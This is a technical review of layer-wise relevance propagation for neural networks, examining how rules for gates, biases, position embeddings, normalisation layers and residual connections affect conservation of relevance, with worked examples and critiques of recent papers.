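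Achtibat and colleagues split the relevance of a product equally among its factors. They derive this rule from the Shapley value, a game theory method that averages each participant's contribution over all orders of joining. With a baseline of zero, the product stays zero until the last factor is included, so each of N factors receives 1/N of the relevance. In the example, SiLU(u) and v receive 0.73 each, and the identity rule passes SiLU(u)'s share to u. LXT applies this uniform rule to elementwise products unless one factor is a constant, in which case the other receives all the relevance.

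The alternative is to detach one factor and send all the relevance through the other. *A Close Look* traces this signal-take-all rule to earlier work on recurrent networks, where gates control how much of a signal passes through. Nishankar and colleagues likewise detach g(a) in gates of the form a·g(a). GELU and SiLU also have this form, and both of their factors are computed from the same sum z. Detaching the gate is therefore equivalent to the identity rule for these functions, and an equal split would return both halves to z.

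When the gate u and the value v of a gated unit are different sums, the choice of rule changes the explanation. If u detects a word and v is nearly constant, the word determines whether the unit responds. Detaching the gate nevertheless gives the word no relevance through u, while splitting the relevance equally between u and v gives it half. Both rules conserve the unit's relevance.

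## Relevance lost to biases and position embeddings

The rules for activation functions and gated units can pass on all the relevance they receive. A linear layer with a bias usually can't, because the bias takes a share of each neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues worked out the size of the gap. Since the contributions sum to z_j − b_j, the LRP-0 messages from neuron j add up to

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (z_j − b_j) / z_j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

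(Their published version also includes ε, which takes a further share.) The factor 1 − b_j / z_j depends on how the bias compares with the summed contributions:

| Sum of contributions | Bias | z_j | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A bias absorbs relevance only when it has the same sign as the sum of the inputs' contributions. If it has the opposite sign and is smaller in magnitude than that sum, the inputs receive more relevance in total than the neuron had. If it has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude, the total relevance the inputs receive has the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance.

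The last two rows are correct. Their sums look wrong only because they leave out the bias's share. Suppose the multiplier is 1, so that relevance equals activation. The neuron in the second row then has a relevance of 0.1, of which its inputs get 1 and the bias gets −0.9. In the third row, the inputs get −1 and the bias gets 2. These are the amounts that the inputs and the bias added to the pre-activation.

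LRP-αβ limits the effect. When Bach and colleagues compute the two denominators, they count a positive bias among the positive contributions and a negative bias among the negative ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, the factor then always lies between −1 and 2. It reaches the upper limit in the second row and the lower limit in the third.

### Giving biases their own relevance

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 leaves exactly b_j · ∂f/∂b_j at each neuron's bias. Adding this up over the whole network gives

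f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

Euler's theorem gives the same result, because doubling all the inputs and all the biases doubles the output. Srinivas and Fleuret introduced this decomposition in 2019 as the full gradient. It restores conservation by counting the contributions of the biases along with those of the inputs. In a convolutional layer, the same bias acts at every position, so its relevance can form a map over the image.

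In the worked network, adding a bias of 1 to h1 raises the output at (1, 1) from 0.1 to 3.1. The inputs keep their relevances of 14.8 and −14.7, which add up to 0.1, and the bias receives the remaining 3. The heatmap looks the same as before, even though the bias now accounts for 97% of the output.

The relevance a bias receives also depends on which input value counts as zero. If a neuron computes 3x and x is 1, the input contributes 3. Subtracting an average of 0.5 from the input and adding a bias of 1.5 leaves the function unchanged, but the input and the bias now contribute 1.5 each. Image classifiers often subtract an average colour from the pixels, so the split of relevance between pixels and biases partly reflects this preprocessing.

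### Returning the bias's share to the inputs

Users who want the input scores alone to add up to the output must move the bias's share somewhere. There are two common ways to do this, and both change what a score means:

| Treatment of the bias on h1 | R(x1) | R(x2) | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias keeps its share of 3 | 14.8 | −14.7 | 0.1 |
| Spread equally over the inputs | 16.3 | −13.2 | 3.1 |
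| Leave the bias out of the denominator | 23.8 | −20.7 | 3.1 |

In the first row, each score is the input's value times the output's slope with respect to that input. Anyone who reports only these scores should also report the missing 3, or readers may mistake 0.1 for the output.

In an example with a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues spread the bias b equally over the V inputs, so each input receives its own term plus b/V. An input then has a nonzero score even if its value or weight is zero, and the size of the extra score depends on the number of inputs. In a single linear classifier, this only shifts every score by the same amount, but in a deep network it also gives relevance to inactive neurons. LRP-0 must then divide that relevance by a pre-activation that may be negative or close to zero, a problem that ReLU networks otherwise avoid.

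Leaving the bias out of the denominator divides the bias's share of the relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. In the table, the bias's share of 3 adds 9 to x1's score and −6 to x2's, so the scores move further apart because of a constant that depends on neither input. Leaving it out can also give an input's relevance the wrong sign. With a single contribution of −1 and a bias of 2, the input's fraction is −1 / −1 = 1, so it receives all the relevance for an activation that it lowered.

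*Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* uses a similar convention for networks that compute in curved space. It assigns no relevance to a bias and leaves all of it with the signal the bias modifies, on the grounds that an explanation should refer to input features and not to fixed parameters. That aim is reasonable, but a bias can account for most of an output even when it receives no relevance. The paper presents the rule as a convention, separate from its theorems.

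### The Normalized Relevance Measure

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, build conservation into the definition of relevance. They start with walks, which are paths that pass through one neuron in each layer. For each connection, they take an unnormalised weight T_ij, such as the contribution z_ij for LRP-0, and divide it by the sum of the weights into the same neuron:

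share of i in j = T_ij / Σ_k T_kj

A walk's relevance is the product of these shares along it and the output's relevance, which is also normalised so that the total is 1. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevances of all walks through it. These values combine like probabilities, except that they can be negative.

Xiong and colleagues prove that hidden layers neither lose nor create relevance, because the shares at every neuron add up to 1. The normalisation also removes the loss from ε. Biases receive no relevance and are left out of the sums, so for a linear layer with LRP-0 this method is the same as the third treatment in the table above. In the worked network it gives 23.8/3.1 ≈ 7.68 and −20.7/3.1 ≈ −6.68.

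The proof requires every sum of weights to be positive. A neuron with a contribution of −1 and a bias of 2 is active but fails this condition. So does any neuron with a negative pre-activation and no bias, which is common in networks with signed activations. Conservation needs only a nonzero sum, because the shares still add up to 1 when the sum is negative. But with a bias, the signs can then be wrong. For the neuron with a bias of 2, the input's share is −1 / −1 = 1, even though the input lowers the neuron's activation.

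Xiong and colleagues demonstrate the value of normalisation on a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. Their sequences have 100 steps, and only step 80 differs between the two classes. The trained network classifies every sequence correctly. Step 80 receives the highest relevance with normalisation, but relevance explodes at the early steps without it. However, the comparison uses LRP-αβ with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which breaks the requirement that α − β = 1. The usual formula then passes on 1.5 times the relevance it receives, so growth over dozens of steps is expected. The experiment shows that a rule should conserve relevance when inputs enter at different depths, but it provides little evidence about biases.

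In their other tests, they took pairs of neurons in different layers, removed each neuron separately and then both together, and calculated how much of the effect depended on the pair. In a small MNIST network, the relevance of walks through both neurons correlated at 0.95 with this joint effect, compared with 0.46 for the sum of the two neurons' ordinary relevances. The result supports tracking walks, but it doesn't show whether biases should receive a share of the relevance, because both methods leave biases out of the explanation.

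### Position embeddings added at the input

Attention by itself has no information about the order of its inputs, so transformers need a separate signal for the position of each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image). Many models add a position embedding P_i to the vector E_i that represents the token's content, and pass the sum z_i = E_i + P_i to the first layer.

For a given position, P_i is a constant, so it takes relevance in the same way as a bias. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier methods violate conservation by ignoring this share. The paper proposes to split the relevance of each coordinate with LRP-ε:

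R(P_i) = P_i · R(z_i) / (P_i + E_i + ε)

In DeiT, an attention-based image classifier, the position embeddings held 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny version, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base. Reporting only the relevance of E_i would omit these amounts.

Restoring the sum doesn't require a new rule, though. If the backward pass stops at z_i, before the split, each token's score already includes both parts. The split makes it possible to see the two parts separately.

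Splitting relevance between content and position embeddings also brings back the cancellation problem. Suppose one coordinate has a content value of 0.5, a position value of −0.4 and a relevance of 1. Ignoring ε, the content receives 5 and the position receives −4. *Revisiting LRP* then keeps only the positive values when it adds up a token's final score, so this coordinate counts as 5 instead of 1. The final scores therefore no longer add up to the output, even though the propagation rule conserves relevance.

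### Rotary embeddings

Llama models use rotary embeddings instead. Attention compares two vectors for each pair of tokens, a query from one and a key from the other. In every layer, rotary embeddings rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its token's position, so the comparison depends on the distance between the tokens.

Rotary embeddings have no added vector to receive relevance, so *Revisiting LRP* treats the rotation matrix as an input. A rotated query is the product of this matrix and the original query. The paper applies AttnLRP's equal split for products, which gives the position half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. Each layer stores this relevance separately, in what the paper calls a sink. A token's final score is the sum of the positive values from all the sinks and the positive values of its content.

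Conservation doesn't require this step. Rotation by a fixed angle is a linear operation without a bias, so LRP-0 can pass all the relevance through it to the query. The paper's conservation proof for rotary embeddings assumes that the older rules already conserve relevance, and the paper proves a violation only for embeddings added at the input.

The equal split is also hard to interpret as a measure of position. If positions start at zero, the rotation leaves the first token's query and key unchanged but still receives half of their relevance. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks* rejects equal splitting for a similar reason. It requires that an operation pass relevance through unchanged as the operation approaches the identity, and proves that an equal split between a signal and its scaling factor can violate this requirement. "Position relevance" in a Llama model therefore partly reflects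 which tokens' queries and keys mattered in each layer, whether or not they mattered because of position.

A third scheme, ALiBi, lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to their distance i − j. *Revisiting LRP* treats i and j as two contributions to this distance and divides its relevance between them. For neighbouring tokens at positions i = 100 and j = 99, LRP-0 would give 100 times the relevance to i and −99 times to j. The printed formula omits the minus sign, so its shares add up to 199 instead of 1. None of the paper's experiments uses ALiBi.

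### Restored sums or added information

*Revisiting LRP* tests its scores on Llama models fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The tests rank a review's tokens by relevance, then add or remove tokens and track the model's output. A good ranking gives a large area under the activation curve (AUAC) and a small area under the curve of squared errors (AU-MSE).

| Model | Relevance used | AUAC, adding | AU-MSE, adding | AUAC, removing | AU-MSE, removing |
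|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Content and position | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Content and position, no separate sinks | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |
| Tiny-LLaMA | AttnLRP | 0.803 | 8.065 | 0.792 | 4.030 |
| Tiny-LLaMA | Position only | 0.788 | 3.918 | 0.788 | 3.947 |
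| Tiny-LLaMA | Content and position | 0.806 | 4.915 | 0.805 | 4.082 |

The combined method beat AttnLRP on every measure for LLaMA-2 7B and on three of four for Tiny-LLaMA. The paper reports a 51.41% reduction in error for Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the position-only scores. The combined method reduced error by 39.1%. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, without fine-tuning, the combined method raised AUAC by about 3% and lowered AU-MSE by about 8%. Position relevance alone did nearly as well on AUAC and slightly better on AU-MSE.

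These gains can't come from restoring lost relevance to the sum, because all these models use rotary embeddings, and ignoring a rotation loses no relevance. The fourth row of the table shows that without the separate sinks, which let the method collect positive values layer by layer, the combined scores are worse than AttnLRP's on three of the four measures. The improvement therefore depends on recording relevance inside each layer before later steps can cancel it, and on discarding the negative part. Both steps add information to the ranking, but neither makes the scores sum to the output. Applying the same positive-only collection to AttnLRP's relevance at each layer, without any rule for positions, would show how much of the gain depends on position.

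DeiT is a better test of whether conservation has an effect, because its position embeddings do receive relevance at the input. When the least relevant patches were removed first, the new method raised the area under the accuracy curve by 6.3 points for Tiny and 2.8 for both Small and Base. Small had the largest share of position relevance but not the largest gain, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. When the most relevant patches were removed first, the new method did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

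The paper's theoretical example of an unfaithful explanation is also more about information than conservation. The example is a tiny attention model whose query, key and value weights are all zero, so its output depends only on ALiBi's distances and a bias in the value layer. Existing rules give both tokens zero relevance, which the paper counts as a failure. But replacing either token with any other would leave the output unchanged, so zero is the correct score for how much each word mattered. A nonzero position score instead measures how the arrangement of the tokens affected the output.

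## Batch, layer and RMS normalisation

Most normalisation layers subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift. For LRP, it matters where the mean and standard deviation come from. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, uses fixed values after training, whereas layer normalisation, common in transformers, computes them from the same activations that LRP is used to explain.

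### Batch normalisation is a linear layer with a large bias

During training, batch normalisation takes its mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch of examples. At test time it uses running averages from training:

y = s·(x − μ)/σ + t

The scale s and shift t are learned. Since μ, σ, s and t are all constants, this is a linear layer with one input, weight s/σ and bias t − sμ/σ.

The bias can be much larger in magnitude than the output. Suppose the incoming value is 1, the mean μ is 0.9 and the standard deviation σ is 0.1, with s = 1 and t = 0. The output is then 0.1/0.1 = 1. If its relevance is also 1, Gradient × Input assigns 10 to the incoming value, because the slope is 10. The remaining −9 belongs to the constant −μ/σ, as in the bias equation for linear layers. The 10 is arithmetically correct, but it is based on the incoming value's distance from zero, even though the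 layer subtracts 0.9 before scaling.

Software can absorb batch normalisation into the linear or convolutional layer next to it. If the linear layer comes first, with weights w and bias b, the merged layer has

w_new = s·w/σ and b_new = s·(b − μ)/σ + t

It computes the same function with one layer fewer. Merging does not remove the 10, however. Suppose input A contributes 3 and input B contributes −2 to the value of 1 in the example. The merged layer has contributions of 30 and −20 and a bias of −9. Counting the bias in every denominator gives these relevances for A and B:

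| Rule | Two separate layers | One merged layer |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 30, −20 | 30, −20 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 7.65, −4.08 | 4.41, −2.35 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 4, −2 | 2, −0.69 |

LRP-0 gives the same answer with or without merging because it multiplies slopes, and the slope of the combined function does not depend on how software divides it into layers. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) made the same point about gradient methods in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, and left them out of their experiments for that reason. The other two rules treat positive and negative terms differently at every layer, so an extra layer changes the result. Merging settles the arbitrary choice of how to divide the function, but it doesn't show that the merged answer is better.

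### Skipping the layer can reverse signs

The simplest alternative is to skip batch normalisation in the backward pass and pass the relevance of y to x unchanged. In the example, A and B then receive 3 and −2, which add up to 1. This conserves relevance and avoids the large numbers.

Skipping the normalisation layer when propagating relevance fails if the layer's input x and output y have opposite signs. Suppose A contributes 1.5 to x and B contributes −2, so x is −0.5. With a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4, y is 0.4/0.4 = 1. If y has a relevance of 1, skipping the layer passes that relevance to x unchanged. LRP-0 then divides by −0.5 and gives A −3 and B 4. These signs are wrong, because A raised the output and B lowered it. Merging the normalisation into the preceding linear layer gives contributions of 3.75 and −5 and a bias of 2.25, so LRP-0 gives both inputs the right sign.

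Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared merging and skipping on small image classifiers. They used positive-weight rules in the hidden layers and judged the heatmaps by eye, looking for red on the object and white in the background. For convolutional networks trained on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they preferred the heatmaps from merging.

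Guillemot and colleagues' fully connected networks gave a different result. The heatmaps highlighted the digits without batch normalisation, but the whole centre of the image with it. This happened whether the layers were merged or skipped, and whether the normalisation came before or after the activation function. All the networks classified at least 97% of the test digits correctly, so poor accuracy can't be the reason. Guillemot and colleagues suggest that the digits' fixed position in the image may be responsible, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network without batch normalisation was given the same centred digits. They advise caution when using LRP on fully connected networks with batch normalisation.

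### Merging in larger networks

In VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, batch normalisation directly follows a convolution, so the formulas above apply. Other orders are harder to merge. If the normalisation comes first, the merged weights are still w·s/σ, and the constant t − sμ/σ passes through the next layer's weights into its bias. But convolutions often pad the edges of an image with zeros, and the original network adds these zeros after the normalisation, so they don't include the constant. The merged bias would have to be different near the edges, which a standard convolution can't do.

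DenseNet, an image classifier in which each block receives the outputs of all earlier blocks, puts a ReLU between the normalisation and the convolution. Pahde and colleagues swap the first two operations. They replace ReLU with a function that returns x wherever the normalised value would be positive and returns the threshold z = μ − tσ/s everywhere else. Normalising afterwards then gives the same result as before, and the normalisation can merge with the convolution. (For a negative scale s, their printed condition is x < −z, but the algebra gives x < z.)

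The swap keeps the function but changes which neurons can receive relevance. With a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an incoming value of 0.5 switches the original neuron off, so it outputs zero. After the swap, the neuron outputs 0.9. If its next weight was 1, it now contributes 9 to the next layer, and a bias of −9 cancels this. LRP-0 can therefore assign relevance to the neuron even though it was off in the original network.

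Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of merging on four pretrained networks, with up to 640 photographs from each of 50 ImageNet classes. One of their settings combined LRP-ε with the z+ rule:

| Network | Drop in class score | Relevance inside the object's box | Sensitivity to small input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
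| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

The arrows run from the original network to the merged one. The score drop comes from blurring the most relevant regions first, so a larger drop is better. Higher is also better in the box column, while lower is better for sensitivity. Merging moved relevance onto the object in all four networks, but the maps became slightly less stable in three of them. DenseNet gained the most, despite the problem with inactive neurons.

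The gains from merging depend on the rule. With LRP-αβ at α = 2 and β = 1, merging made EfficientNet's explanations worse, and the score drop fell from 0.29 to 0.20. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this rule doesn't suit EfficientNet. The network's SiLU activation could be part of the cause. It lets neurons with negative sums carry relevance, and LRP-αβ gives those neurons' inputs the wrong signs.

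Merging also changes which values of γ work best. Pahde and colleagues tested all 2,592 combinations of six γ values across four groups of layers in a VGG-13 network, with and without merging. For the layers nearest the input, the value that gave the most faithful explanations depended heavily on whether they had merged the network. A value of γ tuned on one version may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

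### Layer normalisation removes the sum

Layer normalisation can't merge with a neighbouring layer, because it has no fixed mean or deviation. For one token with features x_1 to x_d, it computes

y_i = (x_i − μ) / √(Var + ε)

Here μ and Var are the mean and variance of that token's features, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift follow, and together they form an ordinary linear step with a bias.

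*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives what Gradient × Input does at this layer. The paper describes averages over tokens or over a channel's activations, but the algebra is the same for any group of numbers that share a mean and a variance, including the usual case of one token's features.

A short derivation multiplies all the features by a common factor k. The mean grows by k and the variance by k², so output j becomes

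k·(x_j − μ) / √(k²·Var + ε)

Its derivative with respect to k, taken at k = 1, is

y_j · (1 − Var / (ε + Var))

By the chain rule, this derivative also equals Σ_i x_i · ∂y_j/∂x_i. Multiplying both expressions by ∂f/∂y_j and adding up over all outputs gives the result of Ali and colleagues:

Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) · Σ_j R(y_j)

The fraction of relevance that survives is ε / (ε + Var). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, this is about 0.001%. Half survives when the variance equals ε, and relevance is approximately conserved only when ε is much larger than the variance.

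The loss follows from scale invariance. Apart from the effect of ε, doubling all the features doubles both the numerator and the divisor, so the output stays the same. The Gradient × Input scores add up to the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion. Here that rate is almost zero, so the scores sum to almost zero, whatever the output is. In a ReLU network without biases, the output grows in proportion to the inputs, so the scores sum to the output and relevance is conserved.

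Ali and colleagues derived the formula by splitting the layer into two steps, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction is linear and has no bias, so it conserves relevance, and all of the loss comes from the division.

LRP had trouble with this kind of division before transformers existed. Local response normalisation, a layer in AlexNet and other early image classifiers, divides each activation by (2 + 0.0001·S)^0.75, where S is the sum of squares over neighbouring channels. In 2016 researchers extended LRP to this layer. When activations are small, the constant 2 dominates the denominator, and Gradient × Input keeps nearly all of an output's relevance. As S grows, this fraction falls, reaching zero at S = 40,000 and approaching −0.5 for very large S. Batch normalisation, and later layer normalisation, largely replaced this layer.

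### Detaching the divisor

Ali and colleagues' repair is to treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. What remains is a linear function of the features, which subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number, and LRP-0 handles it without loss:

R(x_i) = Σ_j R(y_j) · x_i·(δ_ij − 1/d) / (x_j − μ)

The symbol δ_ij is 1 when i equals j and 0 otherwise. The fixed multiplier cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. When the denominator is close to zero, y_j is proportionally small, so the messages stay finite if the relevance of y_j is its activation times a multiplier.

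In PyTorch, the repair is a single call to `detach()` on the square root. Ordinary Gradient × Input on the modified network then returns the LRP result. The full method also detaches the attention weights. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, it took 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for unmodified Gradient × Input, because it computes fewer gradients.

Achtibat and colleagues describe this approach as stopping the flow of relevance through normalisation. For layer normalisation, the flow stops only at the divisor, and all the relevance still passes back through the numerator.

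A token with four features, 10, 4, 2 and −4, shows how the available rules differ. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalised values are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Let the network's output be the first normalised value, 1.4, and ignore ε:

| Feature | Gradient × Input | Divisor detached | Identity rule | Effect of having the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.57 |
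| 4 | −0.256 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.072 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −4 | −0.192 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | |

The last column compares the output with what it would be if the feature were zero. Gradient × Input scores all have the correct sign, but they add up to zero, and the largest feature's score is only a third of its effect.

Detaching the divisor restores the sum and comes close for the first two features, but it gets the sign of the fourth wrong. The value of −4 lowers the mean, which raises the first feature's deviation from it, but it also increases the spread, which shrinks every normalised value. The second effect is larger here, and detaching the divisor leaves it out. Ali and colleagues call the repair a locally linear expansion and describe their rules as "ad-hoc". They chose the rules because they conserve relevance, and nobody has shown that an explanation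 should ignore the spread.

### The identity rule and the mean

The identity rule passes the relevance of each y_i directly to x_i. According to Nishankar and colleagues, AttnLRP uses an identity rule for layer normalisation, but the name can refer to two procedures. If the rule covers only the division, and LRP-0 handles the subtraction of the mean, the result is the same as detaching the divisor. If it covers the whole layer, as in the table, the explanation omits the mean.

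Leaving out the mean causes the same problem as skipping batch normalisation. The third feature has a value of 2 but a normalised value of −0.2, because it is below the mean. If this normalised value were the output, the identity rule would give the feature a relevance of −0.2. If the feature's value of 2 came from contributions of 3 and −1, LRP-0 would then assign them −0.3 and 0.1, so the input that raised both the feature and the output would count as evidence against the output. Detaching only the divisor gives the feature a relevance of 2 · 0.75/5 = 0.3, and the two inputs get 0.45 and −0.15, which have the right signs.

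Keeping the mean produces large relevances that mostly cancel when all the features share a large offset. Adding 100 to each of the four features leaves the normalised values unchanged. With a detached divisor, however, the relevances for the original output of 1.4 become 16.5, −5.2, −5.1 and −4.8. They still add up to 1.4, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 2 to 31.6. The identity rule still gives (1.4, 0, 0, 0). Each rule therefore has a weakness that grows with the mean. The two rules can differ even when the mean is zero, because every feature still affects the mean. For features of 7, 1, −1 and −7, with the first normalised value of 1.4 as the output, a detached divisor gives 1.05, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.35, while the identity rule again gives (1.4, 0, 0, 0).

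Some software might detach the mean as well as the divisor, but detaching more of the layer is not always safer. Layer normalisation then behaves like batch normalisation with fixed statistics, and the mean becomes a bias that absorbs relevance. In the example, the first feature gets 10/5 = 2 and the others get zero, so the sum is 2 instead of 1.4.

### RMS normalisation

Llama and many other language models use RMS normalisation, which drops the mean and divides each feature by the root mean square of all of them:

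y_i = x_i / √(mean(x²) + ε)

RMS normalisation has the same scale invariance as layer normalisation, so Gradient × Input keeps only the fraction ε / (ε + mean(x²)) of the relevance. The fix is simpler, because there is no choice to make about the mean. Detaching the divisor makes each output its own input times a constant, which is equivalent to applying the identity rule. Inputs and outputs always have the same sign, so the reversal in the last example can't occur.

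The rule's omission is also easier to see in RMS normalisation, because one feature can affect another's normalised value only through the divisor. For the features 10, 4, 2 and −4, the first normalised value is 1.71, and it would be larger if any of the other three were closer to zero. Detaching the divisor assigns all 1.71 to the first feature and nothing to the others. A feature that mainly acts to shrink the token's other values therefore gets no relevance for that effect.

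*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) treated the standard deviation as a constant for models with both kinds of normalisation. ALTI-Logit, the main rival method in that comparison, makes the same simplification. Neither method accounts for how the divisor depends on the input, so their agreement on a token would not be evidence that the divisor played no part.

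### Conservation in trained transformers

Ali and colleagues checked conservation on two trained models. One was a transformer that classified SST-2 reviews as positive or negative with 81.3% accuracy. The other was a two-layer Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, which received MNIST digits as graphs of small image patches and recognised them with 97.2% accuracy. For every example, they plotted the sum of the input relevances against the model's output score, so a method that conserves relevance puts every point on the diagonal.

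With the repaired normalisation and attention rules, the points lay much closer to the diagonal than with Gradient × Input on both datasets. Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining deviations to biases in the linear layers. The learned shift at the end of each layer normalisation is another bias. They also plotted three attention-based methods on SST-2, and none conserved relevance.

On MNIST, examples with a high output score tended to have a low Gradient × Input sum. Layer normalisation alone would not produce this pattern, because if every other part of the network conserved relevance, the sums would be close to zero for all examples. Something else must have added or removed relevance in an amount that depends on the output. Attention is one candidate, since Ali and colleagues prove that Gradient × Input breaks conservation there too. Biases and activation functions are others.

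The sum is the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion, so the anticorrelation means that enlarging every input slightly would tend to lower the scores that are high relative to the rest. This correctly describes the model's local behaviour, but it doesn't show which patches produced the score, so reading the numbers as shares of the output would be misleading.

These plots are from 2022 and cover two small models. The normalisation and attention rules change together in them, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from normalisation.

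### A missed layer gives no error message

The repair works only if the software applies it to every normalisation layer. In 2026 Nishankar and colleagues reported that a single unpatched layer makes each token's relevance sum to zero, without an error message. (By the formula above, the sum is a tiny fraction of the correct value, not exactly zero.) In the example with four features, such a layer returns the values in the Gradient × Input column. A heatmap normally shows only the sum over each token's features, which is zero for this token.

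The cause can be subclassing. LRP software typically replaces the computation in a layer class, such as PyTorch's layer normalisation. The timm library, a popular collection of image models, defines subclasses of the normalisation layers with their own versions of the computation. Replacing the parent class's version does not affect these subclasses, so the model runs as before and the backward pass uses the ordinary gradient.

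Nishankar and colleagues therefore patch each concrete class separately. Before computing an explanation, their software also checks whether any normalisation layer that computes its statistics from the input has run an unpatched forward pass, and stops if one has.

They also ran AttnLRP on five image transformers without adding rules for the layers that reduce resolution. The sums below are fractions of the explained score, so 1 is exact. The pointing score is the share of images in which the highest relevance falls on the object:

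| Model | AttnLRP, pointing | AttnLRP, sum | HiLRP, pointing | HiLRP, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

Four of the five AttnLRP sums vanish, which Nishankar and colleagues trace to normalisations in layers that fell back on raw gradients. The inflated sum on Swin-B must have another cause, since an unrepaired normalisation shrinks the total. The maps still located the object in at least 80% of images, because relevances that sum to zero still have a largest value, and scaling a heatmap to its own maximum hides how small they are. Adding up the relevances can therefore reveal a failure that localisation tests can't detect.

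HiLRP's own relevance sums are well below 1. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to LRP-γ in the patch embedding and the early convolutions. But LRP-γ as they define it conserves relevance almost exactly, so it can't explain the loss of 87% of the score on EfficientViT-B1. The cause may be the biases or the way the software applies the rule. *A Close Look* suggests setting all the model's biases to zero and checking that the relevances add up exactly to the new output. This test would distinguish between the two possible causes and would also expose a missed normalisation layer.

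The quantity being explained can also be scale-invariant. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, scores a pair by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. Gradient × Input scores for the image vector therefore sum to exactly zero. Nishankar and colleagues detach the product of the two lengths, as they do with the divisor in layer normalisation.

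Nishankar and colleagues have no satisfactory rule for one remaining case, the group normalisation in MobileViT-v2, a network that mixes convolutions with attention. This normalisation computes one mean and one variance over all positions and channels of an image's activations. Subtracting the mean makes every position depend on the whole image, so a rule that conserves relevance has to spread some of it across the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues tried detaching the mean, but this made localisation worse and did not improve conservation, as expected if the detached mean acts as a bias. They left MobileViT-v2 out of their conservation results.

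## Residual connections and attention

A residual connection adds a block's output to the block's input. For one feature, let s be the value that skips the block, m the value that the block computes, and y = s + m the result. LRP-0 treats the addition as a neuron with two contributions:

R(s) = R(y) · s / (s + m) and R(m) = R(y) · m / (s + m)

The two shares always add up to R(y), because the addition has no bias term that could absorb relevance. In a transformer, however, s and m are signed and can nearly cancel. If s = 10 and m = −9.9, then y = 0.1, and a relevance of 0.1 is split into 10 for s and −9.9 for m.

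The shares can be much larger if the layer above uses a different rule, as with any small pre-activation. If that rule gave y a relevance of 1, the shares would be 100 and −99.

Large shares of opposite sign often cancel in earlier layers, because the block computes m from the same activations that the residual connection carries past it. For example, a feature might receive a share of 10 through the residual connection while the block receives −9.9. If the block computed m by multiplying that feature by −0.99, its share returns to the feature, and the total falls back to 0.1. But if the block is an attention layer that copied −9.9 from another token, one token ends up with 10 and the other with −9.9.

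### Rescaling the two branches

Chefer and colleagues reported this instability in transformers in 2020. In their example, two branches with values e^a and 1 − e^a are added, and the sum has a relevance of 1. For a = 5, the branches receive relevance shares of 148.4 and −147.4, and the magnitudes of these shares grow without limit as a increases. The denominator is the sum of the branches, which is always 1, so the large shares come from the size of the terms.

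Their remedy rescales each branch as a whole. Let S be the total relevance arriving at the addition, and let S_u and S_v be the totals that LRP-0 would give to branches u and v. Every relevance in u is then multiplied by

|S_u| / (|S_u| + |S_v|) · S / S_u

and likewise for v. The new branch totals add up to S, and if S is positive, both lie between 0 and S. In the example they are 0.502 and 0.498.

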